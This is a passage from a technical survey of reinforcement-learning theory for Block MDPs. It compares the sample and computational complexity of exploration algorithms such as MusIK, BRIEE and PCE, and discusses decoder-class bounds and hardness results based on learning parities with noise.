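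A²S¹⁰H⁴(AS³ + log(|Φ|H²/δ)) / ε².

For example, let ε be 0.01. If the best policy reaches a state in 20% of episodes, some policy in the cover reaches it in at least 5%. The cover may entirely miss a state that even the best policy reaches in 0.5% of episodes.

Planning for a reward needs a more accurate cover, because the planning theorem guarantees an ε-optimal policy only if the cover has accuracy ε/(2SH²). This multiplies the exploration bound by 4S²H⁴, which raises the leading powers to S¹² and H⁸. The original table describes every row as the number of samples needed for an ε-optimal policy, but MusIK's row gives only the number needed for the cover.

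The proof compares MusIK with truncated policies, which stop in states that are hard to reach. To define these policies, Mhammedi and colleagues extend the Block MDP with an action that ends the episode. They then go through the levels in order. If no remaining policy reaches a state with probability at least ε′ = ε/(2S), they require all policies to stop there, so MusIK's actions in that state don't affect the comparison. For the other states, ε′ replaces the η_min used in earlier proofs. The researchers show by induction that at every level MusIK reaches each of these states at least half as often as the truncated policy that reaches it most often.

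Taking the stop action in one rare state lowers the probability of reaching any other state by at most ε′, so taking it in S states lowers that probability by at most Sε′ = ε/2. If the best ordinary policy reaches a state with probability p ≥ ε, the best truncated policy still reaches it with probability at least p/2. MusIK achieves half of that, which explains the 1/4 in the theorem. The stop action exists only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't need to identify the rare states.

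Removing the reachability assumption keeps rare states from disrupting the search for other states, but it doesn't make the rare states easier to find. A safety engineer who wants to find a state that the best policy reaches once in 10,000 episodes has to set ε to 0.0001, which contributes a factor of 10⁸ to the bound.

### Why BRIEE's bound grows as 1/ε⁴

BRIEE learns about all levels at once. It follows its latest policy up to each step, takes a random action, and adds the transition to its data. It then refits all decoders, gives larger bonuses to state-action pairs with fewer recorded visits, and plans to maximize the sum of reward and bonus. The resulting policy collects the next batch of data. A decoder may be wrong about images the agent has rarely seen, but later policies can collect the data to correct it. Since BRIEE uses the reward from the beginning, it doesn't need to explore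 parts of the environment irrelevant to the task.

To fit a decoder, BRIEE uses the fact that the true latent state and the action determine the expected value of any function f of the next image. It searches for an f whose expected value the current decoder predicts badly, then refits the decoder to predict the expected values of all the functions found so far. It repeats these two steps until no function has a prediction error above a threshold. This is called a min-max objective because refitting the decoder minimizes the error, while the search for f maximizes it.

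The agent observes the value of f on one random next image, not its expected value. Some functions vary so much that even the true decoder predicts individual values poorly, and a search for large errors would pick those functions. BRIEE therefore subtracts the error of the best decoder in Φ for the same function. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the squared prediction error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. This is slower than the 1/n rate typical of ordinary regression.

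The error in a policy's value is roughly proportional to the square root of the squared prediction error. With n samples, it therefore falls as n^(−1/4) for BRIEE, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary regression. BRIEE needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to reach an error of ε, so making its result ten times as accurate takes 10,000 times as many episodes, compared with 100 times as many for ordinary regression.

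The min-max objective probably does not cause this rate. *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* by Mhammedi, Block and colleagues (2023) improves the analysis of this objective and uses it in an algorithm, VoX, that achieves 1/ε² without minimum reachability. VoX works in all low-rank MDPs, which include Block MDPs. In a low-rank MDP, the probability of moving from x to x′ under action a is a sum of d products φ_k(x, a)μ_k(x′) with unknown factors. The bound for this more general setting is d¹³A²H⁶(d + log|Φ|)/ε², which has a very high power of d.

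### Tests on the lock with 100 levels

Zhang and colleagues tested BRIEE on the lock from the HOMER experiments. To produce an observation, they combined codes for the latent state and the level, added Gaussian noise and mixed the coordinates. With 100 levels, each observation had 128 coordinates. They measured how many episodes each method took to find an optimal policy, using five random seeds for BRIEE and the published results for HOMER. BRIEE also solved locks of all lengths up to 100 levels, always in fewer episodes than HOMER. An optimistic linear method with random features solved only locks with up to 12 levels.

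Two other tests used 30 levels. In one, the latent state depended randomly on the observation, so decodability no longer held. BRIEE's theorem doesn't cover this case, but BRIEE still earned as much reward as an optimistic learner that had the true features, while PPO with a novelty bonus failed completely. In the other, the agent got a reward for every step into a good state. BRIEE learned twice as fast as it did with the original reward and needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than ordinary PPO.

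Mhammedi and colleagues ran MusIK on the same kind of lock, with neural networks as decoders. They stopped once the average reward over 50 episodes reached the maximum of 1. MusIK, HOMER and BRIEE performed similarly on short locks, but with 100 levels the other two needed almost three times as many episodes as MusIK. They took the results for HOMER and BRIEE from Zhang and colleagues and counted three of five seeds for them, which if anything favored those methods. But they also used a shortened version of MusIK that builds each policy by extending the policies for earlier levels. This works in the lock but not in every Block MDP, so the result is weaker evidence about the full algorithm.

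The bounds are far too large to predict such results. HOMER took about 6.5 million episodes to solve the 100-level lock by its own, more lenient criterion, and MusIK took fewer. For the same lock with S = 300, the first term of MusIK's bound is about 10⁴³/ε². The theorems still predict which quantities can affect the number of samples, and they rule out exponential growth in the horizon.

### Newer bounds

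Ordinary MDPs are a special case of Block MDPs, so no general bound for Block MDPs can beat the tabular optimum of SAH³/ε². Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, uses this rate as the benchmark for more structured models. MusIK's bound has the optimal power of ε, but Mhammedi and colleagues acknowledge that its powers of S, A and H are loose.

The best recent improvement for low-rank MDPs that avoids computationally demanding planning is Opt-AC, from *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It needs about H⁵d³A² log|Θ|/ε² episodes, a factor of d fewer than comparable earlier methods. If d equals S, as in the table's entry for Rep-UCB, the bound scales with S³ instead of S⁴. But Θ contains models of the emissions as well as the features, so Opt-AC has the same drawback as Rep-UCB. Huang and colleagues also cite a 2025 algorithm by Tan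 and colleagues whose bound is only linear in its measure of dimension, but which requires solving a much harder optimization problem.

These bounds still leave a gap. *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (2023) proves a lower bound that Huang and colleagues give as HdA/ε². The factor A is therefore unavoidable when the features are unknown, because the agent may have to try every action to distinguish one environment from another. With known features, the number of episodes need not depend on the number of actions.

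van Vuren and colleagues come closest to the tabular rate, but under much stronger conditions. Their algorithm acts at random until it has grouped all n possible observations, and then explores optimistically. Its regret over T steps is at most about H√(SAT) + n(S³A + SH³). The first term corresponds to SAH³/ε² episodes, so once the agent knows the blocks, it learns about as fast as if it had always seen the states. The second term grows with the number of observations, which is prohibitive for images. The result also requires random actions to reach all states reasonably often, which they do not do in the lock.

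*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety constraint that requires the agent to keep the expected total of a second quantity above a threshold while it maximizes reward. The algorithm uses a min-max objective similar to BRIEE's. Over K rounds, both the lost reward and the total constraint violation grow at most as K^(3/4). The average loss therefore falls as K^(−1/4), so reaching an average loss of ε again takes about 1/ε⁴ rounds. The safety guarantee during learning is weak, because rounds that more than satisfy the constraint can offset rounds that violate it. The bound also leaves out the episodes that collect data for representation learning, which are 2H of every 2H + 1.

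### What the user gets at the end

Episode counts are comparable only if the algorithms return equally useful results. OLIVE and Rep-UCB return a policy for one reward. BRIEE returns all the policies it tried, and its theorem applies to an agent that picks one of them at random for each episode. The average value of these policies is within ε of the optimal value, but individual policies, especially early ones, may be much worse.

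PCID returns a decoder, a table of estimated transitions and a policy cover, with error bounds for all three. MusIK's guarantee applies only to its policies. It fits a separate decoder for each pair of levels, with labels that need not agree, and the theorem does not bound how often these decoders are right. MusIK also doesn't return a transition table. An engineer could use its policy cover to collect data and then fit a small model of the system, but would need a separate proof to bound the model's error.

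## What does the choice of decoder class cost?

None of the bounds for Block MDPs with a decoder class contains the number of possible images, but image size still affects them through log|Φ|. A decoder takes the whole image as input, so larger images usually require more parameters. If a network's first layer connects every pixel to each of 100 units, that layer needs a million weights for a 100-by-100 grayscale image and four million for a 200-by-200 one. log|Φ| grows in proportion to the number of weights. A convolutional network avoids this growth by using the same few weights at every position, which amounts to assuming that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

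### From a union bound to log|Φ|

Suppose for simplicity that someone has labeled m images with their latent states, and the learner picks any decoder in Φ that gets all m labels right. Call a decoder bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction κ of images. One particular bad decoder gets all m labels right with probability at most (1 − κ)^m, which is at most e^(−κm). The union bound says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability that any bad decoder in Φ passes the test is therefore at most |Φ|e^(−κm), which is no larger than δ once

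m ≥ (log|Φ| + log(1/δ)) / κ.

For a class of 2^1000 decoders and κ = δ = 0.01, about 70,000 labeled images are enough. The argument uses only the size of Φ. It counts two decoders that differ on a single image as two separate chances of error, so it can greatly overstate the number of labeled images needed.

In a Block MDP, the labels are actions or earlier state-action pairs, which are random even when the latent state is known, so no decoder can predict them perfectly. The proofs therefore compare average losses instead of counting mistakes, but the error bound still contains a log|Φ|/m term. In Mhammedi and colleagues' analysis, the mean squared error of MusIK's predicted probabilities after m episodes is of the order (AS³ log m + log(|Φ|/δ))/m.

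### Infinite classes

The term AS³ log m arises because the function class is infinite. Along with the decoder, MusIK fits a table with one probability for each combination of two decoded states, an action and a roll-out index, or AS³ entries in all. The entries are real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible tables. The usual solution is to choose a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is within a distance ρ of one of them. The size of the smallest such set is called the covering number. The union bound then only has to hold over this set, and the approximation adds an error that shrinks with ρ. Rounding every entry to a multiple of 1/m leaves about m^(AS³) tables, and the logarithm of this number is AS³ log m.

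The same idea works for a network with d real-valued weights if small changes in the weights change the output only slightly. A grid with 1,000 values per weight has 1000^d points, so the logarithm is 6.9d. With 32-bit weights it is 22.2d. In both cases, the logarithm is proportional to the number of weights.

A decoder's output jumps from one state to another, so a tiny change in the weights can change a label. For functions with discrete outputs, theorists often use a combinatorial dimension instead. Jiang and colleagues use the Natarajan dimension for an infinite class of policies. This is the size of the largest set of observations on which the class contains two functions that disagree on every observation, along with every function that matches one of the two on each observation. In their theorem, this dimension and a similar one for value functions replace the logarithm of the class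 size, and the bound gains a factor of A. The class of all functions on n observations has dimension n, so a learner with no prior knowledge still faces a bound that depends on n.

### A network with a million weights

A network with one million 32-bit weights can represent at most 2^32,000,000 functions, so log|Φ| is at most about 2.2 × 10^7. Let S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1. Without constants and other logarithmic factors, OLIVE's bound is

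A²H³S³ log|Φ| / ε² ≈ 3.5 × 10^16 episodes,

and MusIK's is

A²H⁴S¹⁰(AS³ + log|Φ|) / ε² ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 episodes.

At a million episodes per second, OLIVE would take about 1,100 years to run the number of episodes in its bound, and MusIK would take about 110 billion years. The example understates MusIK's bound, because MusIK's S counts the states at all levels together. With ten states at each of the ten levels, S is 100 and the bound rises to about 4 × 10^34 episodes. A tabular learner that observes the latent states needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, or 4 million.

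The decoder class accounts for only part of these numbers. If Φ contained only the true decoder, MusIK's bound would still be about 6 × 10^20. The proof multiplies the regression error by about AS⁵H before comparing it with ε, so in this example the predicted probabilities must be accurate to about 2.5 × 10^−8.

The results on the 100-level lock suggest that such worst-case figures are useless for predicting how much training is needed and don't show that a million-weight decoder is impractical. The figures do mean, however, that a developer who stops after ten million episodes can't cite the theorem as a guarantee.

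However, some dependence on log|Φ| is unavoidable when the decoders are arbitrary. For n observations, this class has log|Φ| = n log S, and the lower bound of van Vuren and colleagues grows with n. With S = 10, the class of networks with a million weights has the same log|Φ| as the class of all decoders for 9.6 million images. The union bound gives the same result for both classes, although a network usually generalizes to similar images and an arbitrary lookup table does not.

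### Counting bits instead of weights

A refined union bound can take this difference into account. Before seeing any data, fix a binary code for the functions in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If L(h) is the length of function h's codeword in bits, the numbers 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1. We can therefore allot h a share 2^(−L(h)) of the permitted failure probability δ, instead of giving all functions equal shares. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate of every h then exceeds its error rate on m independent examples by at most

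√((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

With a billion examples, this gap is about 0.10 if every function has a 32-million-bit code, and about 0.02 for a function with a one-million-bit code.

Researchers call such a bound non-vacuous if it is better than a trivial one, such as an error rate of at most 100%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) credits Dziugaite and Roy with obtaining one for neural networks in 2017. It also describes a 2022 compression method that gave a 40.9% bound on the error rate of MobileViT, an image classifier, on the ImageNet data set. Many of these results apply only to compressed networks or networks with random weights.

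The newest codes are much shorter. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) trains a student model on samples it generates, while a teacher model selects which samples to use. The code records only these selections, which take few bits when the two models make similar predictions. For language models trained with the usual ratio of data to parameters, the code takes about one bit per parameter. Over a hundredfold increase in parameters, larger models had shorter codes at the same loss. With a fixed number of bits per parameter, the code would have grown a hundredfold and the gap in the bound about tenfold.

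*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from a pretrained language model and encodes only the change that further training makes to its weights. A decoder built on a pretrained vision network might benefit from the same approach.

These results don't yet fix the theorems for Block MDPs. The bound above requires independent examples from one distribution, but an exploring agent keeps changing its policy. This is probably manageable, since PCID and MusIK collect a separate batch of data for each regression. A more serious problem is that the code length is known only after training, so the user can't use it to decide in advance how many episodes to collect. An error of one or two percent is also still far larger than the 2.5 × 10^−8 in the example.

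### Clustering without a decoder class

Jedra, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs*, assume nothing about the form of the decoder. The learner has to sort n possible observations into S groups using only the transitions recorded in T episodes of H steps with random actions.

For each action, the algorithm builds an n-by-n table of how often each observation followed another. Observations from the same latent state lead to the same distribution of next observations, so their expected rows are proportional and the expected table has rank at most S. The algorithm approximates each table with one of rank S, which removes much of the noise, and clusters the observations by their rows and columns. It then moves each observation to the cluster that makes its incoming and outgoing transitions most likely, and repeats this step about log(nA) times.

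Jedra and colleagues prove that the expected number of misplaced observations is at least about

n · exp(−(TH/n) · I).

This holds for every algorithm that does at least slightly better than random guessing on all small variations of the problem. Their own algorithm achieves the same form of error, with a smaller constant in the exponent. The number I measures how strongly the transitions distinguish the latent states. The researchers derive it by moving one observation to a different latent state and asking how much evidence the data provide against this altered process. I is zero if two latent states have the same outgoing transition probabilities and proportional incoming ones. PCID's margin γ uses only incoming transitions, so requiring I > 0 is weaker than requiring γ > 0.

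The error rate depends on the number of distinct observations, n, through TH/n, the average number of times each observation appears in the data. With I = 1 and an average of five appearances, the formula gives an error rate of 0.7%. To expect less than one mistake among a million observations, the learner needs about 14 appearances of each, or 14 million steps. In general, expecting less than one mistake requires TH to exceed n log n / I. The method relies on counting repeated observations, so it doesn't suit camera images, which hardly ever repeat. It is better suited to a large but finite list of observations, such as the pages of a website.

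Block structure still saves a lot of data in such cases. Jedra and colleagues show that an agent preparing for any reward, including rewards that depend on the observation itself, needs on the order of n/ε² steps, where ε is the permitted loss per step. Without blocks, it needs on the order of n²/ε². For a single reward, the lower bound is n log(1/ε) + SA/ε², so high accuracy no longer requires visiting every observation 1/ε² times.

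The theory assumes that random actions reach every latent state and that, under each action, all transitions between latent states have comparable probabilities. This rules out the combination lock. In a test with 100 possible observations, two latent states and three actions, the error fell abruptly to zero once there were enough data, except in occasional runs where the initial clustering was poor. The researchers chose transitions whose average over the three actions contained no information about the latent states, so a method that ignored the actions would have failed.

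van Vuren and colleagues use this algorithm to group the observations in the random first phase of their learner, which lasts about nS³A steps, up to logarithmic factors. To bound the expected regret, the researchers had to replace the original guarantee, which holds as n goes to infinity, with an explicit failure probability for finite n. They also proved a worst-case lower bound on misplaced observations that applies to every algorithm.

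If we leave out S, A, H and logarithms, the new regret bound over T steps grows as √T + n, where n is the number of possible observations. An earlier clustering method had a bound of √T + n², and a learner facing n states with no structure loses at least about √(nT) in the worst case. With a million possible observations and ten billion steps, the new bound is about 1.1 million, and the worst-case loss without structure is at least about 100 million. The earlier bound is 10^12, which is more than the agent could lose, since it earns at most 1 per step.

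A small policy class can't replace a decoder class. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) construct locks with two actions and only 2^H candidate policies, so the logarithm of the class size is 0.69H. The learner still needs a number of samples exponential in H, even if it can use a simulator to see what would happen after any image and action. Each good state has about 2^H images and each bad state about 2^(2H), so a guessed image almost always comes from a bad state. The learner also rarely sees an image twice, so it can't tell when it has left the right path.

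Learning becomes possible with a polynomial number of samples if the learner can restart from any image it has already seen and can also start from a distribution that covers all latent states well. Restarting lets it try different actions from the same image and compare the results. This is realistic in a simulator, but a robot can't return to exactly the same camera image.

### When the true decoder is missing

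Realizability remains the standard assumption. Liu and colleagues, for example, assume a finite class that contains the true representation. To see what can go wrong without it, suppose each observation contains two random bits, and the latent state is 1 if they are equal and 2 if they differ. Each bit alone is a fair coin flip in both states, so the best linear predictor ignores the bits and gives every observation the same output. If PCID uses linear functions, it will merge the two states. More data makes the merger more certain, and the result looks the same as when two states do have identical backward vectors.

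Jiang and colleagues analyse a version of OLIVE for imperfect classes of value functions. Let θ be the largest average inconsistency between a candidate's predictions at successive steps that the algorithm tolerates. If the Bellman rank is M and the other assumptions hold exactly, the returned policy is within

ε + 8H√M · θ

of the best policy among the candidates that meet this tolerance. More data reduces ε but not the other term. For H = M = 10, that term is about 253θ. The total reward is at most 1, so the guarantee is empty unless θ is below 0.004.

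Exploration can make an imperfect class worse, because the agent collects data with one policy and then uses the decoder under another. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for least-squares regression. Suppose the best function in the class F is within ε∞ of the truth on every input, and no input is more than C times as common in use as in training. With m training examples, the squared error in use is at most of the order

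C · ε∞² + C · log(|F|/δ) / m.

Only the second term vanishes with more data. For example, a function that is wrong by 0.05 everywhere has the same mean squared training error, 0.0025, as one that is exact on 99% of the training data and wrong by 0.5 on the remaining 1%. A negligible change can therefore make least squares select the second function. If the new policy visits only that 1%, the second function's squared error rises to 0.25, a hundred times as much. In a Block MDP, the 1% could be the images from a state that the old policies rarely reached.

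Amortila and colleagues remove the factor C from the first term with disagreement-based regression, which compares each pair of functions only on inputs where their predictions differ by more than a threshold. A function can then no longer offset a large error in one region with slightly better predictions elsewhere. They also use the method to obtain guarantees for reinforcement learning.

This probably helps less with decoders, because the method needs a function that is close to the truth on every input. A decoder that is accurate on average but confuses two states on one image in a thousand can still cause a large prediction error on that image. Amortila and colleagues show that if the best function in the class is close only on average over the training data, no method that must return a function from the class can avoid the amplification.

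### Choosing the class

A larger decoder class is more likely to contain the true decoder but gives a weaker bound. Doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the log|Φ| term, whereas leaving the true decoder out of the class can cause an error that no amount of data removes. It is therefore usually better to choose a class that is too large than one that is too small, as long as the regression remains solvable. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recommends combining a flexible class with a preference for simple functions. This preference tightens the code-length bound, because a simple decoder has a short code even in a huge class.

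Choosing among candidates during exploration is harder. *FLAMBE* (2020) notes that earlier work on selecting an abstraction either needed data proportional to the number of candidates or did not address exploration. *Provably Efficient Representation Selection in Low-rank Markov Decision Processes* (2021) selects a good representation from a class in which all candidates are correct, and describes replacing |Φ| with log|Φ| as a challenge. *Online Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2020) gives guarantees for choosing from a nested sequence of classes and applies them to problems including those with low Bellman rank.

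The number of latent states is easier to choose. Jiang and colleagues run OLIVE with guesses of 2, 4, 8 and so on for the Bellman rank. If the guess is too small, OLIVE either returns a near-optimal policy or exceeds a limit on its running time, in which case the learner moves on to the next guess. This works because the class still contains a correct value function, which OLIVE keeps with high probability.

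The user has no equally reliable way to tell that the class lacks the right decoder. If a larger class predicts clearly better on fresh data, the smaller one was inadequate. In the two-bit example, adding products of bits to the linear functions would reveal the problem. But equal losses don't show that either class is large enough. For example, if the latent state depends on whether three random bits contain an odd or even number of ones, linear functions and products of two bits both predict no better than a constant.

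## How much computation does it take?

A class of 2^1000 decoders adds little to a sample bound, but a computer testing a billion billion of its roughly 10^301 functions per second would need about 10^283 seconds to test them all. A modest data set may therefore be enough to identify a good decoder that no computer could find by exhaustive search. Golowich and colleagues note that without further assumptions about the decoder class Φ, the known algorithms for Block MDPs take time polynomial in |Φ|, even when their sample complexity grows only with log|Φ|. Faster algorithms exist for a few simple classes, such as shallow decision trees.

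Supervised learning is just as hard in the worst case, yet gradient descent usually finds a good network in practice. Theorists therefore assume that the optimization works, treat it as a call to an oracle, and ask what else an algorithm has to compute. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time apart from its oracle calls. HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK are all oracle-efficient, but each uses a different oracle. BRIEE's oracle has to solve a min-max problem, which is often harder for gradient methods than ordinary minimization. A guarantee is weaker if it assumes a stronger oracle, so it is useful to know the weakest oracle that suffices.

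### Labels for one observation or for two

In one-context regression, the learner receives independent pairs (x, y), where y is 0 or 1 and

E[y | x] = f(φ⋆(x))

for some unknown function f from latent states to numbers between 0 and 1. It must return a predictor R whose average squared error, E[(R(x) − f(φ⋆(x)))²], is at most ε.

For example, suppose an agent in the stochastic lock starts in a good state and acts at random. Let x be the next observation, and let y be 1 if the agent took action L, which usually leads to state 1. Then f is 0.9 for state 1, 0.1 for state 2 and 0 for the dead end. An accurate predictor therefore separates all three states without state labels.

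In two-context regression, the learner receives triples (x₁, x₂, y) with

E[y | x₁, x₂] = f(φ⋆(x₁), φ⋆(x₂)),

and must predict y from both observations. The two observations may be related only through their latent states.

HOMER's real and fake transitions fit this form. Suppose the three states at some level of the lock are equally common, and L is a good action in state 1 but leads to the dead end from state 2. The agent observes x₁ and takes L, and x₂ is either the real next observation or a fake one. If x₂ is from state 1, the pair is real with probability 0.84 when x₁ is from state 1, and with probability 0 when x₁ is from state 2. A predictor given only x₂ can't distinguish these two cases.

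### When exploration is harder than prediction

One-context regression is enough for exploration if the agent can construct informative labels. In a process with deterministic transitions, such as the simplest combination lock, the agent's action works as a label because different actions lead to different states. Regression is also enough if the horizon is one, or if the agent already has data that cover all the states.

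Golowich and colleagues designed a process in which actions are useless as labels. Each latent state consists of a counter and a fresh random bit. The agent's action is a guess at the bit, and the counter counts correct guesses. Every fixed sequence of actions is right half the time on average and produces the same distribution over latent states, so an agent learns nothing by comparing two sequences. An agent that can decode the bit always guesses right, but otherwise the probability of guessing right at all H steps is 2^−H.

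The proof that exploration is harder than regression also requires observations that are hard to decode, but not too hard. It uses learning parities with noise (LPN), where the task is to find a secret string k of n bits. Each sample contains a random n-bit string u and the bit ⟨u, k⟩ + e modulo 2, where ⟨u, k⟩ is the number of positions at which both strings have a 1. The noise e is 0 with probability 1/2 + δ and 1 otherwise. Without noise, a computer can find k quickly by solving linear equations. With noise, about n/δ² samples still determine k, but nobody knows a fast way to compute it.

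A smaller example contains the main idea. There are two latent states, 0 and 1, and one action, which is also 0 or 1. The first state b is random, and the second is b plus the action, modulo 2. Each observation from state b has three parts:

(u, ⟨u, k⟩ + e + b, an encryption of b with key k).

The encryption makes the process decodable, because anyone who knows k can recover b. Without k, the learner must rely on the noisy bit.

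Suppose a label in regression equals b with probability 1/2 + ε. Adding it to the noisy bit cancels b and leaves an LPN sample, whose bit is correct with probability 1/2 + 2δε. An explorer has no label for b, but it can cancel b by adding the noisy bits of its two observations and subtracting its action. Both noise terms remain, so the result is correct with probability only 1/2 + 2δ². With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.5002 for regression and 0.500002 for exploration.

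The proof shows that the explorer can't avoid this loss. A policy that reliably reaches state 0 must choose the action equal to b, so its actions can serve as labels and reveal k. An efficient explorer would therefore solve the noisier LPN problem. The time to solve LPN is assumed to grow faster than any polynomial in 1/δ, so replacing δ by δ² greatly increases that time.

In this two-step example, random actions reach each state half the time, so the example rules out only covers that come close to the best possible probabilities. The full proof uses the counter process to rule out weaker covers as well. For any constant C, Golowich and colleagues construct a family of Block MDPs in which exploration takes at least (HAS log|Φ|)^C times as long as regression.

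The theorem compares exploration and regression within this family, not for all Block MDPs with decoders in Φ. Regression is easy only for observations that some policy in one of these processes could produce, with labels that depend on that process's latent state. This restriction seems fair because an explorer's data would normally have this form. A more important limitation is that the observations are partly encrypted, whereas the doors in a photograph of a room are plainly visible. The result rules out a general proof that regression is enough, but it is weak evidence that exploring with a camera is hard.

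A companion theorem covers tasks with a reward. Its proof uses a counter process scrambled with a pseudorandom permutation, a standard tool for encryption. Any algorithm that uses a one-context oracle needs exponential time or an exponentially accurate oracle. Regression is also intractable for these scrambled processes, so the theorem shows that the oracle doesn't help, but not that exploration is harder than regression.

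### The assumption after the discoveries of 2026

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which many hardness proofs had assumed. ETH stated that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula of three-variable clauses, takes at least 2^(cn) time for n variables and some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's algorithm needs about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps.

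Golowich and colleagues' separation doesn't assume ETH, and the new algorithm doesn't seem to threaten LPN. As Computational Complexity explains, the algorithm speeds up another problem only if translating that problem into 3-SAT adds few variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that n log n variables are already too many. The obvious translation of LPN needs a variable for each sample to mark whether its label is wrong. At the assumed noise level, δ = 2^(−n/log log n), there are far more than n log n samples. The companion theorem also looks safe. It only requires that breaking the permutation takes time 2^(ℓ^c) for a key of ℓ bits and some c > 0, which is much less than the new algorithm's running time.

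*Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes another result found by AI, a quantum algorithm for RingLWE and ModuleLWE. These relatives of LPN are problems about structured lattices, and new encryption standards are based on them. LPN doesn't have this structure, and the LPN assumption is about ordinary computers. Three papers released with the algorithm support the security of lattice-based encryption, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

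Apparently no attack published in 2026 breaks LPN. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, published a month before the refutation of ETH, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) still called LPN's hardness a foundational assumption in cryptography. The best general algorithm is still Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as much faster than brute force but far from polynomial.

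However, a slightly faster algorithm would refute the version that Golowich and colleagues assume. At their noise level, the best known running time is 2^(O(n/log log log n)), and a running time of 2^(O(n/log log n)) would be enough. Such an improvement would undermine the proof without making exploration practical. A similarly small improvement in an exponent refuted ETH. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

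Some other hardness results in reinforcement learning do assume ETH, including one for POMDPs whose observations reveal little about the state. Researchers may be able to prove weaker versions of these results. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a hypothesis that remains plausible, which rules out only algorithms that run in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for a constant ε > 0.

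### An oracle that is both necessary and sufficient

In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster prove that two-context regression is enough for exploration. Their algorithm, PCE, builds a policy cover level by level, as HOMER does. To get from level h to level h + 1, it goes through four steps:

1. For each action, collect real and fake pairs of observations, and use two-context regression to estimate the probability that a pair is real.
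2. Draw a set of reference images at level h. The fingerprint of an image at level h + 1 is the list of its estimated probabilities with every reference image and every action.
3. Draw many images at level h + 1, and keep one only if its fingerprint clearly differs from those of the images already kept.
4. For each kept image, reward the agent for reaching images with nearly the same fingerprint, and optimize a policy for this reward from the last step backward.

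HOMER's proof requires η_min > 0. PCE removes this requirement by repeating the procedure SH times. It adds the policies from each round to a backup set, and later rounds collect half of their data using that set. The proof first sets aside states that rarely appear in the current data, using truncated policies much as the proof for MusIK does. If a new policy reaches one of these states often enough to matter, the backup set covers that state from then on. This can happen at most SH times, because there are at most SH combinations of state and level. PCE returns at most S²H² policies, and for every latent state, at least one of them reaches it with probability within ε of the maximum.

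The number of episodes is polynomial if the oracle's sample complexity is, but the polynomial is enormous. One of PCE's internal error tolerances contains the factor (ε/(4 + HS))^64, which is about 10^−162 for ε = 0.1, S = 3 and H = 10.

Rohatgi and Foster also prove the converse, that any efficient exploration algorithm can be turned into an efficient algorithm for two-context regression. Given a sample (x₁, x₂, y), a program simulates an environment. It gives x₁ to the exploration algorithm, whose action is a guess a between 0 and 1. It then returns x₂ with probability 1 − (a − y)², and a special failure observation otherwise.

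Suppose y is 1 in 80% of cases with a given x₁ and a given latent state behind x₂. Always guessing 1 avoids failure 80% of the time, but always guessing 0.8 avoids it 84% of the time, which is the best possible rate. So the policy that reaches a latent state most often is also the best predictor of y for that state. The explorer returns such a policy for every latent state, and one-context regression learns which policy to use for each x₂.

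The converse requires the decoder class to have two extra latent states that every decoder recognises, one of which supplies the failure observation. This condition is mild because adding two such states to any decoder class doesn't make regression much harder. If two-context regression is intractable for a class, a better exploration method can't avoid that difficulty in the worst case.

### Predictions without a decoder

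A proper learner must return a decoder from Φ and a table that assigns a prediction to each latent state. An improper learner may return any program that predicts accurately. For example, it may fit a large neural network to data from a linear decoder.

Proper learning is NP-hard for many classes, but theorists think improper learning is unlikely to be. Most earlier algorithms for Block MDPs assume a proper oracle. PCE can use an improper one because it compares only predictions. Its oracle only has to work on independent data that fit the model. Rohatgi and Foster doubt that a proper oracle is necessary for exploration, since an exploration algorithm has to return policies, which need not contain a decoder.

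The weaker assumption makes verification harder. Like MusIK, PCE returns policies but no small model to inspect, and its theorem doesn't show that images with similar fingerprints share a latent state. PCID returns a decoder, but its usual form assumes a proper oracle.

### Returning to an earlier observation

Exploration is computationally easier if the agent has reset access, meaning it can restart from any observation it has already seen. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) calls this a local simulator and distinguishes it from a generative model, which can start from any state.

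With resets, one-context regression is enough. Rohatgi and Foster's algorithm for this case, PCR, saves a set of reference images. It repeatedly returns to one of them at random, takes a random action, and records the next image. For each reference image i and action a, it then learns to predict from the next image alone whether it came from i and a. If s_i is the latent state of image i, the ideal prediction for a next image from state s′ is

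p(s′ | s_i, a) / Σ p(s′ | s_j, ã),

where the sum runs over all reference images j and actions ã. These predictions do the same job as PCID's backward vectors, but PCR doesn't need a decoder for the previous level because it chose the starting image itself.

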